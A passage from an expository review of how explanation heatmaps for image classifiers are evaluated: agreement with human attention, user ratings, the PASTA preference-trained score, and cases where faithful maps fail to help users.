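Kares and colleagues then tested whether participants made better estimates for the classes whose maps scored better. They compared seven scores across three groups, and 12 of the 21 comparisons were significant. Only five of those 12 were in the direction they expected. In the other seven, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, participants with Grad-CAM or LIME did better when the maps were less stable.

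Deletion and the share of the map inside the box were the most promising scores, because all their significant associations were in the expected direction. However, the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for other differences between the 12 classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced an association.

### Agreement with human attention

Researchers also compare explanation maps with records of where people look or which regions they mark as important. Low agreement may mean that the network used poor evidence, that the map misrepresents the network, or that people are wrong about which regions matter. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, therefore gave the selected regions to both people and a network and compared how well each classified them.

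They made four versions of each of 60 photographs, which covered six kinds of scene, and each version showed only the most important 5% of the image. The first version chose that 5% from the eye movements of 25 other people, and the second from outlines that those people drew. The third used a Grad-CAM map of a ResNet-152, and the fourth used an XRAI map of the same model. XRAI combines integrated gradients over connected regions, so it selects whole pieces of the image instead of scattered pixels.

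Participants read a label, saw the visible piece and decided whether the two matched. In the second experiment, with 24 participants, wrong labels always came from a similar scene, such as "wheat field" for a desert. The error rates were:

| Regions chosen by | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
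| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM did badly on objects because it often selected only the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill. In images of offices, XRAI often selected a computer monitor, which was hard to recognize because it looked like a dark square without its surroundings. On indoor scenes, Grad-CAM's regions were as good as those chosen by people, so neither method was better for every kind of image.

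Largely the same Grad-CAM and XRAI regions were easy to classify for people and for the ResNet-152, but their results differed on the regions that people had chosen. A region can therefore be informative for a person and not for the network, or the reverse. The task also differs from using a map in practice, because participants had to recognize a scene from a fragment and never judged a model's answer.

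According to Müller and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that maps of human eye movements had higher fidelity to a network's behaviour than maps from four explanation methods. But an eye-movement map stays the same whatever network it is supposed to explain, so it would fail any test that randomizes the network's weights.

Agreement with people may also fail to distinguish between models. Attention rollout maps correlated about equally with human importance maps in a model trained to match people (0.38) and in one that was not (0.393). Either the training hardly changed which regions the model relied on, or the rollout maps did not show the change. In the 2021 visual question answering study by Ray and colleagues, agreement with human attention was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

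### Ratings and preferences

People's ratings can predict performance when both concern the same task. Müller and colleagues also asked 32 of their participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how well each visible piece showed its scene. On average, XRAI scored higher than Grad-CAM for objects (8.6 versus 6.7) and lower for indoor scenes (4.5 versus 7.2). The ratings followed the same pattern as the errors. However, these participants knew the correct label and could see whether the piece fitted it. Someone looking at a classifier's map can't check in the same way whether the classifier used the highlighted region.

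Users' general impressions seem less informative. In the study by Kares and colleagues, the three groups differed significantly in accuracy but not in trust or satisfaction. The Munich radiologists rated nearly half of the attention maps useful, yet their diagnoses hardly changed.

Hernandez and colleagues had six people rate ViT-Explainer, their web tool for browsing attention, but didn't measure the participants' performance. Such a study can reveal that an interface is confusing, but it can't show whether people understand vision transformers better after using it.

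### A score trained on preferences

PASTA, from *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026), replaces human raters with a model that predicts their ratings. The team first had 24 annotators rate explanations for 1,000 images from four datasets. The explanations came from 20 methods and seven classifiers. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps, and the other six list concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak", with a weight for each. Five annotators answered six questions about each of the 21,100 explanations, giving 633,000 ratings.

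The first question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the predicted class, which is close to a definition of plausibility. Others were about whether people could trust the explanation and whether it was easy to understand. Two were about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. None tested whether the annotators could predict the classifier's behaviour or find its mistakes.

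The annotators preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts on five of the six questions. They generally rated maps of a ResNet-50 higher than maps of a vision transformer or CLIP, perhaps because many of the methods were developed on ResNet-50. For the two transformer-based models, Kazmierczak and colleagues' preprint lists methods including Grad-CAM and its variants, LIME and SHAP, but not raw attention, rollout or gradient-weighted attention, so PASTA has no ratings of the main maps designed for transformers.

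One of the methods annotators tended to prefer was EigenCAM, which maps the strongest pattern of variation in a layer's activations. Like rollout, it gives the same map for every class, so people can like a method that would fail the class test.

Kazmierczak and colleagues build the score by laying the heatmap over the image and passing the result through a pretrained image encoder, such as CLIP's. If the explanation is a list of concepts, they turn it into a sentence and pass it through the text encoder instead. A small network then learns to predict the annotators' most common rating from the resulting vector and the class label.

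The test used images and explanation methods that were not in the score's training data. The best version of the score had a rank correlation with the annotators' most common rating of 0.50 on the first question and 0.25 on ease of understanding. A randomly chosen annotator's ratings had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 on the same questions, though these may be inflated if the most common rating included that annotator's own vote.

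A score like this can help developers identify maps that people are likely to find confusing before they pay for a user study. It can also detect changes in how maps look. For larger versions of CLIP, scores fell for maps made from activations but not for LIME and SHAP. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect that the high-norm background tokens described by Darcet and colleagues caused the drop.

But the score can't measure faithfulness, because it doesn't use the classifier the map is supposed to explain. A heatmap of a dog gets the same score whether or not the classifier relied on the dog. The score can't measure usefulness either, because its training data contain opinions but no record of what people could do with the maps.

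Optimizing a map for the score makes the problem visible. RISE weights each random mask by the classifier's score, and Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced part of this weight with the predicted preference:

w = λS_preference + (1 − λ)S_classifier

When λ is 0, the method is ordinary RISE, and when λ is 1, the classifier's response has no effect. For one photograph of a home or hotel, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered a faithfulness score from 0.098 to 0.033. The map began to highlight invented regions and leave out others. For a second photograph, faithfulness hardly changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that a map optimized only for preference may not be useful.

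The preprint also compares the score with an earlier benchmark of the maps people expect and describes their rankings of three methods as consistent. Both rankings place guided backpropagation last, but they differ on whether RISE or Grad-CAM comes first. Guided backpropagation's predicted rating was 1.85, compared with 3.15 for Grad-CAM, but participants in the study by Kares and colleagues were about equally satisfied with the two methods. This suggests that predicted preferences may not match what another group of people reports.

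### When a faithful map doesn't help

A faithful map can still leave out what a person needs to know. A map that highlights a fox's ears shows where the evidence is, but not whether the model responded to their size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why no map helped participants with the two kinds of fox. They used a neural network to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. With wolves and huskies, participants could learn the model's rule just by noticing that the map highlighted the background. Their explanation is plausible, but the study had only three tasks, and the fox task may have been harder for some other reason.

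A map also adds little when people already do the task well. Someone who can see that a bird is not a lorikeet can reject that label without a map. If people judge 95 of 100 answers correctly on their own, even a perfect map can raise their accuracy by only five percentage points, and a small study would probably miss the improvement.

In other cases, users lack the knowledge to interpret the map. A heatmap highlighting a dog's body doesn't help users who don't know how a Gordon setter differs from a Bernese mountain dog. Training examples provide some of this knowledge, which may be why they helped with ordinary dog photographs. With adversarial photographs, however, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and users tended to accept the wrong label.

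People may also need to learn how to read the map. Kares and colleagues explained the maps to their participants, tested them with three questions and excluded anyone who failed twice. Their results therefore apply to people with some instruction, and users without any may benefit less from a heatmap.
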